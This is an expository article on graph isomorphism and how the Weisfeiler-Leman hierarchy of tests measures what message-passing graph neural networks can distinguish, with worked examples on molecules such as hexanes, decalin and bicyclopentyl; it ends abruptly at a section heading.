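# Graph isomorphism and the Weisfeiler-Leman hierarchy as a measure of what neural networks can tell apart

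## Graphs, isomorphism and the networks being tested

A graph neural network is a trainable function that takes a graph, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, and returns a prediction about it, such as whether the molecule is toxic. For some pairs of different graphs, a network of a given design computes the same output under every setting of its weights. If only one molecule in such a pair is toxic, the network will mislabel one of the two however it is trained. The Weisfeiler-Leman tests, a family of procedures decades older than most of these networks, help identify these pairs. Each test tries to decide whether two graphs have the same structure. Since 2019, researchers have rated a network by the weakest test that separates every pair of graphs the network can separate.

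### One graph, many numberings

A graph consists of a set of vertices and a set of edges, where each edge joins two different vertices. The four carbon atoms of methylcyclopropane and the bonds between them make up a graph. Three of the atoms form a triangle, and the fourth is attached to one corner. One chemist might number the triangle 1, 2 and 3 and the attached atom 4, with corner 3 as its neighbor, which gives the edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 3–4. Another might number the attached atom 1, its neighbor 2, and the other two corners 3 and 4, which gives the edges 1–2, 2–3, 2–4 and 3–4.

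The two lists differ, and so do the adjacency matrices, the tables in which a computer usually stores a graph, with a one in row i and column j if an edge joins i and j and a zero otherwise. But renaming 4 as 1, 3 as 2, 1 as 3 and 2 as 4 turns the first list into the second. Such a renaming is called an isomorphism. It is a one-to-one map from the vertices of one graph onto the vertices of another, under which two vertices are neighbours exactly when their images are. Two graphs are isomorphic if such a map exists. The carbon skeleton of cyclobutane, a square, also has four vertices and four edges, but it is not isomorphic to that of methylcyclopropane, because every vertex of the square has two neighbours and the hanging atom in methylcyclopropane has only one.

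Four vertices can be numbered in 24 ways, but the triangle with its tail has only 12 different matrices, because swapping the numbers of the two corners not attached to the tail leaves the matrix unchanged. With 20 vertices there are more than two quintillion numberings. A prediction about a molecule should not depend on which numbering a database uses. This requirement is called permutation invariance, and it means that renumbering the vertices does not change the output. The number of edges is invariant, but the number of neighbours of vertex 1 is not, because it is two in the first numbering above and one in the second.

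An invariant is often a multiset, a collection in which order does not matter but repetitions count. The neighbour counts of methylcyclopropane's skeleton form the multiset {{1, 2, 2, 3}}, and those of cyclobutane's form {{2, 2, 2, 2}}. When an invariant takes different values on two graphs, the graphs cannot be isomorphic, but equal values do not prove that they are.

### Message-passing networks

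Kostylev's *Foundations of Graph Neural Networks* explains why an ordinary neural network works badly when a graph's matrix is fed to it as a long row of numbers. The row has a fixed length, so a network built for 20 vertices cannot take 21. The network also needs many weights, with 31,250,000 in the first step alone for a grid of 250 by 250 vertices, one number per vertex and 500 neurons in the next layer. The worst problem here is that the answer may change with how the vertices are numbered, so the network would have to learn from examples that the 12 matrices of methylcyclopropane all represent the same graph.

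A message-passing network avoids these troubles. Every vertex v holds a vector of numbers x(v), which at the start encodes its label (the chemical element, say) or is the same constant everywhere. The network then runs through L rounds, called layers, and finishes with one pooling step:

xₜ(v) = UPDATE( xₜ₋₁(v), AGGREGATE {{ xₜ₋₁(u) : u a neighbour of v }} ) for t = 1, …, L

output = READOUT {{ x(v) after round L : v a vertex }}

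AGGREGATE combines the neighbours' vectors into one, typically by taking their sum, their average or the largest value in each position. UPDATE combines the result with the vertex's own previous vector. In Kostylev's basic version, UPDATE multiplies the vertex's own vector by one matrix of weights and the sum of its neighbours' vectors by another, adds a third set of weights, and maps each entry to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts these weights. All vertices share them, so the same network can run on a graph of any size. READOUT turns the final vectors into one answer for the whole graph. AGGREGATE and READOUT both take multisets as input, so the numbering of the vertices doesn't affect the output.

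In a simple example, every vertex starts with the number 1, each round adds the neighbours' numbers to the vertex's own, and the readout is the sum of all the vertices' numbers.

| | Triangle with tail | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1, 1, 1 (total 4) | 1, 1, 1, 1 (total 4) |
| After one round | 2, 4, 3, 3 (total 12) | 3, 3, 3, 3 (total 12) |
| After two rounds | 6, 12, 10, 10 (total 38) | 9, 9, 9, 9 (total 36) |

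With one layer, this network gives methylcyclopropane and cyclobutane the same output, but with two it separates them. A readout that took the largest number would have separated them after one round, because that number is 4 for methylcyclopropane and 3 for cyclobutane. One setting's failure is weak evidence about an architecture, so theorists consider all settings at once. The expressive power of a model is the set of graph pairs that some choice of its parameters separates. Kostylev warns that the literature uses the term for several notions, including which functions a network can compute exactly and which it can approximate, and calls the one meant here distinguishing power. If no setting separates two graphs, training cannot separate them, but even if one does, training may fail to find it.

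### How hard the isomorphism problem is

An invariant network that separated every pair of non-isomorphic graphs would decide graph isomorphism, because comparing its outputs on two graphs would show whether they are isomorphic. Whether any fast procedure can decide isomorphism is a long-standing open question in computer science.

"Fast" here means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for graph isomorphism. The problem is in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, because checking a given renaming takes only a pass over the pairs of vertices. Nobody has shown that it is NP-complete, meaning as hard as anything in NP, and *Groups, Graphs, Algorithms* (Babai, 2018) describes increasingly strong evidence that it is not. Part of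 the evidence is that if graph isomorphism were NP-complete, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes built on NP, would collapse to its second level, which most theorists think unlikely.

László Babai, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, announced the fastest known general algorithm for graph isomorphism in late 2015. It runs in quasipolynomial time, meaning exp(p(log n)) steps for n vertices and some polynomial p, which is more than any polynomial but far less than an exponential as n grows. Eugene Luks set the previous record, exp(O(√(n log n))), in 1983. According to an update to Quanta Magazine's *Algorithm Solves Graph Isomorphism in Record Time* (2015), Babai withdrew the quasipolynomial bound on 4 January 2017, after Harald Helfgott had found an error, and announced a repair five days later. The repaired bound stands. The algorithm combines a Weisfeiler-Leman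 test, whose dimension grows with the logarithm of n, with permutation group theory to handle what colouring cannot.

The AI-produced mathematics of 2026 has not settled whether graph isomorphism can be solved in polynomial time. OpenAI's October 2026 release contained 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). Fortnow's index of the theoretical results, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), lists no new algorithm for graph isomorphism, although it has an entry on the computational complexity of Weisfeiler-Leman refinement. It also lists no proof that a polynomial-time algorithm is impossible. Because graph isomorphism is in NP, such a proof would also show that P differs from NP, and Fortnow still described that question as open on 3 December 2026, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy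 Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

These results make little difference to people who need to compare actual graphs. Babai states that the quasipolynomial theorem has little relevance to practical computation. Helfgott's analysis puts the running time at 2 to the power O((log n)³). If all the hidden constants are one and the logarithms are base 2, this bound falls below the 1983 one only beyond about five million vertices. The constants are surely not one, so this figure is only a rough illustration.

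Practical solvers, of which Brendan McKay's Nauty is the best known, instead begin with colour refinement, the fastest Weisfeiler-Leman test, which repeatedly splits the vertices into classes according to the classes of their neighbours. In a large random graph, every vertex very probably ends up in a class of its own after two rounds. Only one renaming can then match the classes, and the solver checks it directly. If some class still holds several vertices, the solver puts one of them in a class of its own, refines again, and backtracks if that choice fails. It uses symmetries found along the way to skip whole branches of the search. Researchers have built graphs on which the branching grows exponentially, but Babai remarks that such behaviour has become harder and harder to demonstrate. The result about random graphs is a poor guide to chemistry, because molecules, unlike random graphs,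 are full of repeated rings and chains.

### From chemical indexing to a scale for networks

Chemists needed a way to recognise the same molecule under different atom numberings before computer scientists took up the problem. In 1965 H. L. Morgan described a method that the Chemical Abstracts Service used to give each molecule a unique identifier. *Weisfeiler and Leman go Machine Learning* (Morris, Lipman and colleagues, 2021) describes the core of the method: each atom starts with its number of neighbours, then repeatedly takes the sum of its neighbours' values, until the number of different values stops growing. The method already describes each atom by ever wider surroundings, but each step discards the atom's own previous value, and different neighbour values can have the same sum. In methylcyclopropane, the neighbour counts 1, 3, 2, 2 become 3, 5, 5, 5 after one step, so the ring atom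 attached to the methyl group, which initially had a different value from the other two ring atoms, now has the same value as them.

Boris Weisfeiler and Andrey Leman published their paper in 1968, in the Soviet journal *Nauchno-Technicheskaya Informatsia*. Its subject was the reduction of a graph to a canonical form, a standard version that comes out the same for all isomorphic graphs. Their procedure colours pairs of vertices, and they were after symmetry: Weisstein, in *Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm*, notes that the link to the graph's automorphism group, the set of renamings that map the graph onto itself, was central to their study. Colouring single vertices is a simpler idea with a separate history. Cai, Fürer and Immerman (1992), in *An Optimal Lower Bound on the Number of Variables for Graph Identification*, call it old and basic and use the name "naive vertex classification". Machine-learning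 papers now call it 1-WL, which is somewhat generous to Weisfeiler and Leman. (Many of the same papers write "Lehman"; Leman preferred the spelling without the h.)

Colour refinement entered machine learning in 2009, when Nino Shervashidze and Karsten Borgwardt used it to measure how similar two graphs are. They ran it for a fixed number of rounds, counted how often each colour occurred in each graph, and multiplied the counts colour by colour, so that two graphs scored high if they shared many colours. Methods of this kind dominated learning on graphs for several years, but Christopher Morris and colleagues explain that they register only exact matches between pieces of two graphs and may miss partial similarity. Message-passing networks replace the colours with vectors of real numbers and the fixed recolouring rule with a trainable one. In 2019 two groups, one led by Morris and the other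 by Keyulu Xu, independently proved that such networks cannot distinguish any two graphs that colour refinement fails to distinguish, and that suitably built ones match it.

That result made colour refinement useful as a yardstick, partly because the test is imperfect. Isomorphism would be a poor yardstick because it would put every current model in the same category, "not known to be complete". No fast model is known to separate all non-isomorphic graphs, and a fast invariant model that provably did so would settle the open problem. Colour refinement is incomplete in ways that mathematicians have studied for decades. It is also invariant, so graphs with different results are never isomorphic, and it is fast, taking on the order of (n + m) log n steps on a graph with n vertices and m edges.

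Placing a model on the scale takes two arguments. The first shows that whenever the test gives two graphs the same colours, the model gives them the same output for every choice of weights. The test is then an upper limit on what the model can distinguish, and this can be proved before anybody trains it. The second shows that for each pair of graphs the test separates, some choice of weights lets the model separate them too, so the model reaches the limit. A model that exceeds the limit of colour refinement has to be compared with a stronger test. The higher-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman tests, which colour tuples of vertices, form a hierarchy of increasingly strong tests that require increasing amounts of computation. A more expressive model is not necessarily better at its task. Kostylev points out that a less expressive architecture has more prior knowledge built in, which it does not have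 to learn from examples.

Machine-learning papers number the levels of the hierarchy as k-WL, where 1-WL and 2-WL are equally strong and 3-WL is the first stronger level. Theoretical computer scientists usually use k-WL for a stronger "folklore" version, which machine-learning papers call k-FWL. For k of 2 or more, k-FWL is as strong as (k+1)-WL, so "2-WL" in a theory paper generally has the same strength as "3-WL" in a machine-learning paper.

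## Running colour refinement and finding where it fails

Colour refinement takes two graphs and returns either "not isomorphic", which is a proof, or "possibly isomorphic", which settles nothing. It has four steps:

1. Give every vertex of both graphs a starting colour that encodes its label, such as its chemical element. If the vertices have no labels, give them all the same colour.
2. Recolour all the vertices at once. The new colour of a vertex consists of its old colour and the multiset of its neighbours' old colours.
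3. Count the vertices of each colour in each graph. If any colour has different counts in the two graphs, stop and answer "not isomorphic".
4. If the two graphs together have no more colours than before the round, stop and answer "possibly isomorphic". Otherwise go back to step 2.

In symbols, the colour of a vertex v after round t is

cₜ(v) = ( cₜ₋₁(v), {{ cₜ₋₁(u) : u a neighbour of v }} )

Because each new colour contains the old one, two vertices with different colours never become the same colour later, as they could in Morgan's method. Each round therefore either splits some class of equally coloured vertices or leaves every class unchanged. Once a round splits no class, no later round will split one either. Theorists call the final colouring stable.

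Different colour counts prove that the graphs are not isomorphic because an isomorphism would preserve colours. Suppose f is an isomorphism from one graph to the other. Each vertex v starts with the same colour as f(v). If this holds for all vertices after some round, the neighbours of v and of f(v) have the same multiset of colours, so v and f(v) also have the same colour after the next round. The colour counts would therefore match in every round.

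The colours soon become long nested expressions if written out in full, so programs replace each new one with a short number. Both graphs must use the same table of numbers. If a program numbered each graph's colours separately, it would give colour 1 to every vertex in both a square and the complete graph on four vertices, and would miss that each vertex has two neighbours in the square and three in the complete graph. *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* (Sato, 2020) specifies a hash function that never gives two different colours the same number. A hash function that sometimes gave different colours the same number would weaken the test, but the test would still never report that two isomorphic graphs are "not isomorphic".

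### Two hexanes

The carbon skeletons of 2-methylpentane and 3-methylpentane are both paths on five vertices, numbered 1 to 5 in order, with one extra leaf, numbered 6. The leaf is attached to vertex 2 in 2-methylpentane and to vertex 3 in 3-methylpentane. All vertices start with the same colour, so after the first round a vertex's colour depends only on its degree, the number of neighbours it has. In the table, a second-round colour is the vertex's degree followed by the multiset of its neighbours' degrees.

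| Vertex | 2-methylpentane, round 1 | Round 2 | 3-methylpentane, round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 {{3}} | 1 | 1 {{2}} |
| 2 | 3 | 3 {{1, 1, 2}} | 2 | 2 {{1, 3}} |
| 3 | 2 | 2 {{2, 3}} | 3 | 3 {{1, 2, 2}} |
| 4 | 2 | 2 {{1, 2}} | 2 | 2 {{1, 3}} |
| 5 | 1 | 1 {{2}} | 1 | 1 {{2}} |
| 6 | 1 | 1 {{3}} | 1 | 1 {{3}} |

After one round, both graphs have three vertices of colour 1, two of colour 2 and one of colour 3, so the test continues. After two rounds, the colour 1 {{3}}, which marks an end atom next to the branching point, occurs twice in 2-methylpentane and once in 3-methylpentane, so the test stops and returns "not isomorphic".

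### Hexagons, triangles and other regular graphs

Colour refinement cannot distinguish a cycle of six vertices from two separate triangles. Both graphs have six vertices and six edges, and every vertex has two neighbours. All the vertices start with the same colour. In the first round, each vertex has two neighbours of that colour, so all twelve vertices again receive the same colour. The number of colours has not grown, so the test stops and returns "possibly isomorphic". But the graphs are not isomorphic, because the six-cycle is connected and the pair of triangles is not.

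The same thing happens with all regular graphs, the graphs in which every vertex has the same number of neighbours. Let G and H be two unlabelled graphs with n vertices each, in which every vertex has d neighbours. Suppose that after some round all 2n vertices have the same colour c, as they do at the start. In the next round every vertex receives the colour ( c, {{c, …, c}} ) with d copies of c in the multiset, so all 2n vertices again share one colour. Each graph has n vertices of that colour in every round, and the test never separates G from H. (If the graphs have different values of d, the first round separates them.)

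Sato gives the example of two molecules with regular carbon skeletons, decaprismane and dodecahedrane. Both are C₂₀H₂₀, and every carbon atom in them is bonded to three others. The carbon atoms in decaprismane form two ten-membered rings stacked as a prism, while those in dodecahedrane form a dodecahedron with twelve five-membered rings. Including the hydrogen atoms does not help colour refinement tell the molecules apart, because every carbon has exactly one.

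Graphs don't have to be regular to defeat the test. Decalin and bicyclopentyl, both C₁₀H₁₈, are a pair that Sato and *Breaking the Limits of Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2021) both use. Decalin is two six-membered carbon rings that share a bond. Bicyclopentyl is two five-membered carbon rings with a bond between them. Each skeleton has ten atoms and eleven bonds, and colour refinement ends with the same three colours in both:

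| Colour | Atoms in each molecule | Carbon neighbours of each atom |
|---|---|---|
| P: has three carbon neighbours | 2 | one P, two Q |
| Q: next to a P | 4 | one P, one R |
| R: the rest | 4 | one Q, one R |

Including the hydrogens again makes no difference, because in both molecules each P atom carries one and each Q or R atom carries two. Every bond is single, so a message-passing network that receives all the atoms, elements and bond types still gives the two molecules the same output. It lacks the ring sizes. Decalin has two cycles of length six and one of length ten around the outside, whereas bicyclopentyl has two of length five. Counting closed walks of length five, which start and end at the same atom, would separate the molecules. Bicyclopentyl has 20, one for each starting atom and direction around a ring, and decalin has none because all its cycles have even length.

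You can prove from a table like this one that colour refinement cannot separate two graphs, without running it. A partition of the vertices into classes is equitable if all vertices in a class have the same number of neighbours in each class. *On the Weisfeiler-Leman Dimension of Fractional Packing* (2019) states that colour refinement fails to separate two graphs exactly when they have a common equitable partition with the same neighbour numbers. The classes must also have the same sizes in both graphs. For regular graphs the table has a single row.

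### What equal colours mean

A colour is a compressed description of a tree. The tree for a vertex v has v as its root, with a branch to each of v's neighbours. Every other vertex in the tree branches to all its neighbours except its parent. A vertex that is reached more than once is drawn as a new point each time, so the tree is infinite if v is connected to a cycle. This is the unfolding tree of v. *Universal covers, color refinement, and two-variable counting logic* (Krebs and Verbitsky, 2014) calls it the universal cover. Two vertices have the same colour after t rounds exactly when their unfolding trees are the same down to depth t. Colour refinement therefore fails to separate two graphs exactly when, for every tree, both graphs have the same number of vertices that unfold into it.

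Every vertex of the six-cycle unfolds into a path that is infinite in both directions, and so does every vertex of a triangle. The tree does not show whether a walk along it has returned to its starting point in the graph after three steps, after six or never. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) uses similar trees, called computation trees, to describe the most information that a network's vector for a vertex can contain after a given number of layers. A message-passing network therefore cannot determine, for example, the length of a graph's shortest cycle. Two graphs agree on all unfolding trees exactly when every tree has equally many homomorphisms into both.

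The same failures can be described with matrices. A renaming of the vertices corresponds to a permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and column and 0s elsewhere. If A and B are the adjacency matrices of G and H, the renaming is an isomorphism exactly when PA = BP. Fractional isomorphism relaxes this condition by replacing P with a doubly stochastic matrix D, which has no negative entries and whose rows and columns each sum to 1. The graphs are fractionally isomorphic if some such D satisfies DA = BD. Gottfried Tinhofer proved, as Morris and colleagues recount, that colour refinement fails to separate two graphs exactly when they are fractionally isomorphic.

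For the six-cycle and the two triangles, D has 1/6 in every position:

```
A (six-cycle)    B (two triangles)    D
0 1 0 0 0 1      0 1 1 0 0 0          1/6 1/6 1/6 1/6 1/6 1/6
1 0 1 0 0 0      1 0 1 0 0 0          1/6 1/6 1/6 1/6 1/6 1/6
0 1 0 1 0 0      1 1 0 0 0 0          1/6 1/6 1/6 1/6 1/6 1/6
0 0 1 0 1 0      0 0 0 0 1 1          1/6 1/6 1/6 1/6 1/6 1/6
0 0 0 1 0 1      0 0 0 1 0 1          1/6 1/6 1/6 1/6 1/6 1/6
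1 0 0 0 1 0      0 0 0 1 1 0          1/6 1/6 1/6 1/6 1/6 1/6
```

Each entry of DA is 1/6 times the sum of a column of A, and each entry of BD is 1/6 times the sum of a row of B. All these sums are 2, so every entry of both products is 1/3, and DA = BD. D matches one-sixth of each vertex of the six-cycle to each vertex of the triangles. It is also the average of six permutation matrices, one for each cyclic shift of the numbering, none of which is an isomorphism.

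In general, the entry for two vertices is one divided by the size of their class if they share a colour, and zero if they do not. *Dimension Reduction via Colour Refinement* (2013) states this rule for the rows and columns of a single matrix. For decalin and bicyclopentyl, it gives 1/2 between P atoms and 1/4 between two Q atoms or two R atoms. Finding a D is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve in polynomial time. The hard part of graph isomorphism is requiring every entry to be a whole number.

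*Fractional hypergraph isomorphism and fractional invariants* (2020) lists the matching number, the largest number of edges that can be chosen so that no two share a vertex, among the quantities that a fractional isomorphism need not preserve. The matching number is three for the six-cycle and two for the pair of triangles, so no message-passing network computes it correctly for all unlabelled graphs, however many layers the network has.

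Logic gives another description, through the sentences that are true of a graph. Grohe (2021), in *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, describes a language called C₂. Its formulas can state that two vertices are equal or adjacent, combine statements with "and", "or" and "not", and use counting phrases of the form "there are at least p vertices such that". They may use only two variable names, x and y, though they can use each name repeatedly. This formula separates the two hexanes:

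∃≥2 x ( ¬ ∃≥2 y E(x, y) ∧ ∃≥1 y ( E(x, y) ∧ ∃≥3 x E(y, x) ) )

Here E(x, y) means that x and y are adjacent. The formula is true of a graph exactly when at least two vertices x have fewer than two neighbours and are adjacent to some y that has at least three. It is true of 2-methylpentane and false of 3-methylpentane. The last part reuses the name x for a new vertex, so from there on the formula can no longer refer to the original x.

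This is why C₂ cannot express that a graph contains a triangle. The obvious way to express it is to name three vertices and state that each pair is adjacent. A formula with only two variables has to reuse one of them to name the third vertex, and then it cannot check the edge between that vertex and the one it dropped. No other C₂ sentence works either, because two graphs satisfy the same C₂ sentences exactly when colour refinement fails to separate them, and it fails to separate the six-cycle from the two triangles. Counting phrases make C₂ stronger than it may look. Grohe points out that "every vertex has at least d neighbours" takes two variables in C₂ but at least d + 1 in ordinary first-order logic.

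Grohe also distinguishes colour refinement from strict 1-WL, which counts the colours of both the neighbours and the non-neighbours of a vertex. The two are equally strong for comparing whole graphs, and machine-learning papers generally treat them as one test. They differ for comparing single vertices in different graphs. Colour refinement gives a vertex on a five-cycle the same colour as a vertex on a six-cycle, while strict 1-WL tells them apart after one round because they have different numbers of non-neighbours. A message-passing network behaves like colour refinement here, so its prediction for a vertex on an unlabelled cycle cannot depend on the cycle's length.

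### Where the test succeeds

Colour refinement identifies every tree, meaning that it separates the tree from every graph not isomorphic to it. Unfolding a tree gives back the same tree, whereas a graph with a cycle has an infinite unfolding. A graph with no cycle but several components has fewer edges than a tree with the same number of vertices. The test therefore identifies molecules without rings, such as the two hexanes. *Graph Isomorphism, Color Refinement, and Compactness* (2015) extends the result to forests, which are graphs made up of several trees. The extension needs its own proof because the test can identify two graphs individually but fail to identify the graph made by putting them side by side. For example, it identifies a triangle and a square, but it cannot separate the two together from a seven-cycle.

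The best-known success is a theorem about random graphs. In *Random Graph Isomorphism* (1980), Babai, Erdős and Selkow proved that, among all graphs on n numbered vertices, the share on which a very simple method fails tends to zero as n grows. Picking one of these graphs at random amounts to tossing a fair coin for each possible edge. The method first sorts the vertices by their number of neighbours and takes the top r, where r is 3 log₂ n rounded down. In almost all graphs these r vertices have different numbers of neighbours, so that number identifies each of them. The method then describes every other vertex by which of the r it is adjacent to. There are 2ʳ possible descriptions, more than n³/2, and fewer than n²/2 pairs of vertices that could share one, so the expected number of pairs that do is below 1/n.

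Two rounds of colour refinement are at least as informative as this method. The first round records how many neighbours each vertex has, and the second records which of the r recognisable vertices are adjacent to it. Babai and colleagues bounded the probability of failure by n to the power −1/7 for large n. This bound shrinks slowly and is still about 14% at a million vertices. The slow decrease reflects the crude method and its proof more than colour refinement itself, because Babai and Luděk Kučera soon showed that colour refinement fails with a probability that falls exponentially in n.

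The graphs in this theorem are much denser than most real ones. A random graph on 20 vertices has about 95 edges, whereas a molecule with 20 atoms might have 20 bonds. In *Smoothed analysis for graph isomorphism*, Anastos, Kwan and Moore (2024) also covered sparse graphs, proving that colour refinement almost always suffices for random graphs unless the average number of neighbours stays near a constant as the graph grows. Even then, the only obstacles are connected components with exactly one cycle, which a program can easily handle separately.

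Anastos and colleagues also started from arbitrary graphs, including regular ones, and made random changes. If every pair of vertices switches between adjacent and non-adjacent with a probability slightly above (log n)/n, colour refinement gives every vertex its own colour with a probability that tends to one. The graphs that defeat the test are fragile in this sense, which helps to explain why practical isomorphism solvers rarely get stuck. The result is less reassuring for chemistry, because this many changes would make a molecule such as decalin unrecognisable. For its ten carbons, (log n)/n is about 0.23, so about ten of the 45 pairs would change, almost as many as the molecule has bonds. This is only an illustration, since the theorem concerns large graphs.

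*Graph Isomorphism, Color Refinement, and Compactness* gives a procedure that decides whether colour refinement separates a given graph from every graph not isomorphic to it. The procedure takes no longer than colour refinement itself, up to a constant factor. Running colour refinement on real datasets can show how often they contain non-isomorphic pairs that it fails to separate.

### What the test costs

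A direct implementation recolours every vertex in every round, which can take on the order of nm steps for n vertices and m edges. Faster programs, which descend from John Hopcroft's work on simplifying finite automata, run in near-linear time, on the order of (n + m) log n. When a class splits, they count neighbours in all of its parts except the largest. They can skip the largest because all vertices of one colour had the same number of neighbours in the old class, so subtracting the counts for the other parts gives the count for the largest. They count a vertex's edges again only when its class has shrunk to half its former size or less, which can happen at most log₂ n times. Morris and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm in a broad family of such methods does better.

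The number of rounds has little effect on the running time of the faster programs, but it determines how deep a network must be, because each layer of a message-passing network performs at most one round. Every round except the last must add at least one colour, and a graph with n vertices has at most n colours, so the colouring is stable after at most n − 1 rounds. On a path, the first round distinguishes the two ends from the other vertices, and each later round moves one vertex further inwards, so refinement takes (n − 1)/2 rounds, rounded down. Kiefer and McKay (2020), in *The Iteration Number of Colour Refinement*, proved that infinitely many graphs need all n − 1 rounds. In these graphs, each round splits exactly one class into two. The smallest, apart from a single vertex, have ten vertices, and there are exactly 16 of that size.

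These counts are for a single graph. Krebs and Verbitsky showed that when the test runs on two graphs at once, the colours can keep splitting for almost 2n rounds, even though each graph alone settles in fewer than n. In such cases the colour counts of the two graphs differ by round n at the latest, which ends the test, so the extra rounds are useful only for comparing individual vertices. Kiefer and de Mel (2025), in *A Classification of Long-Refinement Graphs for Colour Refinement*, proved that for n ≥ 3, no two graphs with at most n vertices have colour counts that first differ in round n − 1.

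Krebs and Verbitsky constructed pairs that come close to that limit, needing at least n − 8√n rounds, which is 9,200 for graphs with 10,000 vertices. A network with five layers cannot separate such a pair, although the full test does. A shallow network does as well as the full test on almost all random graphs, but on long chains and other graphs with many similar neighbourhoods, its depth can limit it more than the test does.

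## Running the higher-dimensional tests

Every vertex in a six-cycle or a triangle has two neighbours, and colour refinement cannot determine whether those neighbours are adjacent to each other. The higher-dimensional tests instead colour ordered lists of k vertices, called k-tuples, so that a colour can record how several vertices are related. A vertex may occur more than once in a tuple, so a graph with n vertices has nᵏ k-tuples. The procedure is otherwise the same as colour refinement, with tuples in place of vertices.

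The starting colour of a tuple describes the subgraph on its vertices and keeps track of which vertex is in which position. Two tuples (v₁, …, vₖ) and (w₁, …, wₖ) start with the same colour if the vertices in each position have the same label and if, for all positions i and j,

- vᵢ = vⱼ exactly when wᵢ = wⱼ, and
- vᵢ is adjacent to vⱼ exactly when wᵢ is adjacent to wⱼ.

In an unlabelled graph, each pair of vertices starts with one of three colours: S for the same vertex twice, A for two adjacent vertices, and N for two different vertices that are not adjacent. Edge labels, such as bond types, can be included in these starting colours. *Temporal Exploration and Rendezvous via Weisfeiler-Leman Colorings* (2026) does this for networks whose edges appear and disappear, by labelling each edge with the set of time steps at which it is present.

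### Two update rules

Both versions of the test recolour a tuple by replacing its entries, one position at a time, with every vertex w of the graph. Write v[w/i] for the tuple v with w put in position i, and V for the set of vertices. The new colour cₜ(v) is then:

| k-WL | k-FWL |
|---|---|
| ( cₜ₋₁(v), {{ cₜ₋₁(v[w/1]) : w in V }}, …, {{ cₜ₋₁(v[w/k]) : w in V }} ) | ( cₜ₋₁(v), {{ ( cₜ₋₁(v[w/1]), …, cₜ₋₁(v[w/k]) ) : w in V }} ) |

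k-WL collects k separate multisets of n colours each. k-FWL collects one multiset of n lists, where each list holds the k colours that a single vertex w produces in the k positions. Taking the lists apart gives the k-WL multisets, but nothing in those multisets shows which colours came from the same w. For the same k, k-FWL is therefore at least as strong as k-WL.

Neither rule makes sense for k = 1. Replacing the only entry of a one-vertex tuple leaves just w, so either rule would collect the colours of all vertices and ignore the edges. By convention, 1-WL and 1-FWL both mean colour refinement.

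The six-cycle and the two triangles show the difference between the rules. The cycle has vertices 1 to 6 in order, and the triangles have vertices 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6. Each graph starts with 6 pairs of colour S, 12 of colour A and 18 of colour N. The pair (1, 2) is adjacent in both graphs. For each vertex w, the table gives the colour of (w, 2) followed by the colour of (1, w).

| w | Six-cycle | Two triangles |
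|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, S | A, S |
| 2 | S, A | S, A |
| 3 | A, N | A, A |
| 4 | N, N | N, N |
| 5 | N, N | N, N |
| 6 | N, A | N, N |

2-FWL compares each two-colour entry as a unit. For the pair (1, 2), the entry "A, A" occurs once in the triangles, because vertex 3 is adjacent to both 1 and 2, and never in the six-cycle, where adjacent vertices have no common neighbour. The same is true of every other adjacent pair in each graph, so after one round the 12 adjacent pairs of one graph have a different colour from the 12 of the other, and 2-FWL returns "not isomorphic".

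2-WL compares the left-hand colours and the right-hand colours separately. On each side it finds one S, two A and three N for both graphs, which shows only that vertices 1 and 2 have two neighbours each. The S and N pairs match across the graphs too, so no class splits and 2-WL returns "possibly isomorphic", as colour refinement does.

One round of 2-FWL counts the common neighbours of every pair of atoms, which is enough to separate decaprismane from dodecahedrane. Opposite corners of a four-membered ring in decaprismane have two common neighbours, while no two carbon atoms in dodecahedrane have more than one. Separating decalin from bicyclopentyl takes at most two rounds. The first round gives pairs at distance two different colours from pairs further apart. The second round then separates the molecules, because an adjacent pair on a five-membered ring of bicyclopentyl has an atom at distance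 two from both its members. No adjacent pair in decalin has one, because such an atom would create a closed walk of length five, and decalin has none.

### One hierarchy, two numberings

The equivalence of k-FWL and (k+1)-WL is easiest to see for k = 2. 3-WL colours triples (u, v, w). To update a triple, it replaces the third entry by every vertex x and collects the colours of the triples (u, v, x). This multiset depends only on u and v, so it can serve as a colour for the pair (u, v). Replacing the first entry likewise gives a colour for (v, w), and replacing the second gives one for (u, w). A triple's new colour therefore combines its old colour with the colours of its three pairs.

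The colour of the pair (u, v) is the multiset of colours of the triples (u, v, w) over all vertices w. By the previous step, each triple's colour is determined by the colours of (u, v), (u, w) and (w, v), which 2-FWL collects. 3-WL therefore makes the same comparisons as 2-FWL but stores the results on triples. The same argument works for any larger k.

2-WL is no stronger than 1-WL because the colour of a pair (u, w) depends only on its starting colour, which encodes whether u and w are adjacent, and the separate colours of u and w. The colour of u is then updated using the colours of all other vertices, grouped into neighbours and non-neighbours. This is the strict version of 1-WL that Grohe describes, which is as strong as colour refinement for comparing whole graphs.

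| Machine-learning name | Folklore name | Usual name in theory papers | Variables in the matching logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-WL, 2-WL | 1-FWL | 1-WL | 2 |
| 3-WL | 2-FWL | 2-WL | 3 |
| 4-WL | 3-FWL | 3-WL | 4 |
| (k+1)-WL | k-FWL | k-WL | k + 1 |

Papers that use different columns seem to contradict each other. Döring and Neuen (2026), in *The Classical Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm Stabilizes in O(n) Rounds*, recall that 2-WL is a complete isomorphism test for almost all regular graphs. A machine-learning paper will state that 2-WL cannot separate any two regular graphs with the same number of vertices and the same degree. Both statements are true because the theorists' 2-WL is 2-FWL. Likewise, the theorem that "3-WL" identifies every planar graph (one that can be drawn in the plane without crossing edges) is about 3-FWL, so a machine-learning paper should state it for 4-WL.

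The surest way to tell which numbering a paper uses is to check whether its update rule collects one multiset of lists or several multisets of single colours. A statement that 1-WL and 2-WL are equally strong also indicates the machine-learning numbering. The theorists' numbering has the better historical basis, since they use 2-WL for the procedure that Weisfeiler and Leman published in 1968. Neil Immerman and Eric Lander and, independently, Babai and Rudolf Mathon later extended it to k-tuples.

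### Logic with more variables

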